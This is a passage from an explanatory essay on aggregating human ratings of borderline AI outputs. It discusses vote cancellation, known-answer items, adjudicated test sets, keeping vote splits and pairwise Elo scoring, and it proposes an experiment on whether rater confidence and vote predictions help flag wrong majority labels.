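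To reduce the number of votes, Liao and colleagues used more than a million answers to predict which raters would disagree with the majority on which items, then simulated cancelling those votes before anyone cast them. This removed 35% of the votes and left more than 99.9% of the majority labels unchanged. That saving is useful if the majority is right, but they measured quality by agreement with the original majority, so we can't tell from their result whether the cancelled votes were mistakes or well-founded objections. They acknowledge that dissenting answers can contain useful information. Their method kept collecting votes when at least 20% of an item's earlier votes disagreed with the majority, but it could still cancel votes from a smaller informed minority, and the prediction gap depends on those votes.

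A team can use **items with known answers** to find unreliable raters, correct stated confidence and choose the gap at which to flag an item. These items have to resemble the rest of the work, as two of the researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues stressed, because unrepresentative items systematically fail to reveal problems. The team also needs many such items. If 5% of majority labels are wrong, 200 known items will include only about ten wrong majorities. A flag that catches six of the ten could have a true catch rate from 26% to 88%. Estimating a 60% catch rate to within 10 points takes about 1,800 known items.

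A small set of adjudicated items can be valuable for testing a model. Krause and colleagues had more than 1.6 million training images but adjudicated only 3,737 for tuning their model and 1,958 for testing it. Increasing the image resolution seemed to improve the model's detection of mild or worse disease by less than one point when they tested it against majority labels. When they tested it against adjudicated labels, the same change raised the discrimination score from 0.952 to 0.984. A team with a limited budget might therefore adjudicate its test set first, because wrong labels there can hide real improvements.

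**Keeping all the votes.** Some of the researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues needed one label per item, even though they believed their items were truly ambiguous. When the later use allows it, a team can store the 9–6 split instead. A classifier trained on all 15 votes would learn to give "acceptable" a probability of about 60%, whereas one trained on the majority label would approach 100%. If the reply is actually a violation, 60% still favours the wrong label, but it leaves more room for caution. For disputes about values, the split may be the most accurate record of what people think. It can't settle questions of fact, such as whether a dose exceeds a limit, so those still need adjudication.

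Raters can also compare two outputs and say which is worse, instead of labelling each one. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) converts such comparisons into scores with the Elo system used to rank chess players. In its simulations of subjective tasks, this reduced both random error and bias more than majority voting did. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $N\log N$ for $N$ items, so 2,000 items require about 2.2 times as many comparisons as 1,000. The scores rank outputs by severity, but the team must still choose the score at which an output counts as a violation.

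### An experiment to test each signal

The studies so far do not show how much each signal would add for borderline AI outputs. To find out, researchers could collect 800 outputs whose correct labels can be established without the raters, such as code they can run, claims they can check, or cases the guideline's author decided in advance. They could use a separate pilot panel to choose items difficult enough that the majority is wrong on about a quarter of them.

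The researchers would randomly assign raters to four groups, with 15 raters per item in each. The first group would only vote, the second would vote and state confidence, the third would vote and predict the vote, and the fourth would do all three. Comparing the groups' votes would show whether the extra questions change people's labels. Prelec and colleagues' general-knowledge respondents took 17 seconds to give all three answers. At that rate, the 48,000 ratings would take about 227 hours.

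The researchers would use half of the items to set the flagging rules and the other half to test them. They would use the fourth group's answers to rank the 400 test items by how likely their majority labels are to be wrong. They would do this four times, using the votes alone, the votes with confidence, the votes with predictions, and all three. The 100 most doubtful items in each ranking would then go to review. The important comparison is with the votes alone, because a team can already flag close votes without asking raters for confidence or predictions.

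Suppose that 100 of the 400 majority labels are wrong, and that the team finds 45 of them using votes alone and 60 using votes and predictions. If 25 errors are found only with predictions and 10 only without them, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. With 80 items and the same proportions, the split would be 5 to 2, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance 45% of the time.

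A fair test would also give each method the same total rater time. If the extra questions double the time per rating, the group that only votes should have 30 raters per item instead of 15. The researchers could draw smaller panels at random from the collected ratings to see whether the gap still helps with three, five or nine raters. To estimate how often flags would be right in ordinary work, they would give difficult items less weight, to match how often such items occur there.

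The team could repeat the experiment with a persuasive but wrong AI suggestion on some items, to see how often the gap misses this kind of shared error. Asking a separate group to label the same items without the suggestion would show how many of the wrong majorities the suggestion caused.
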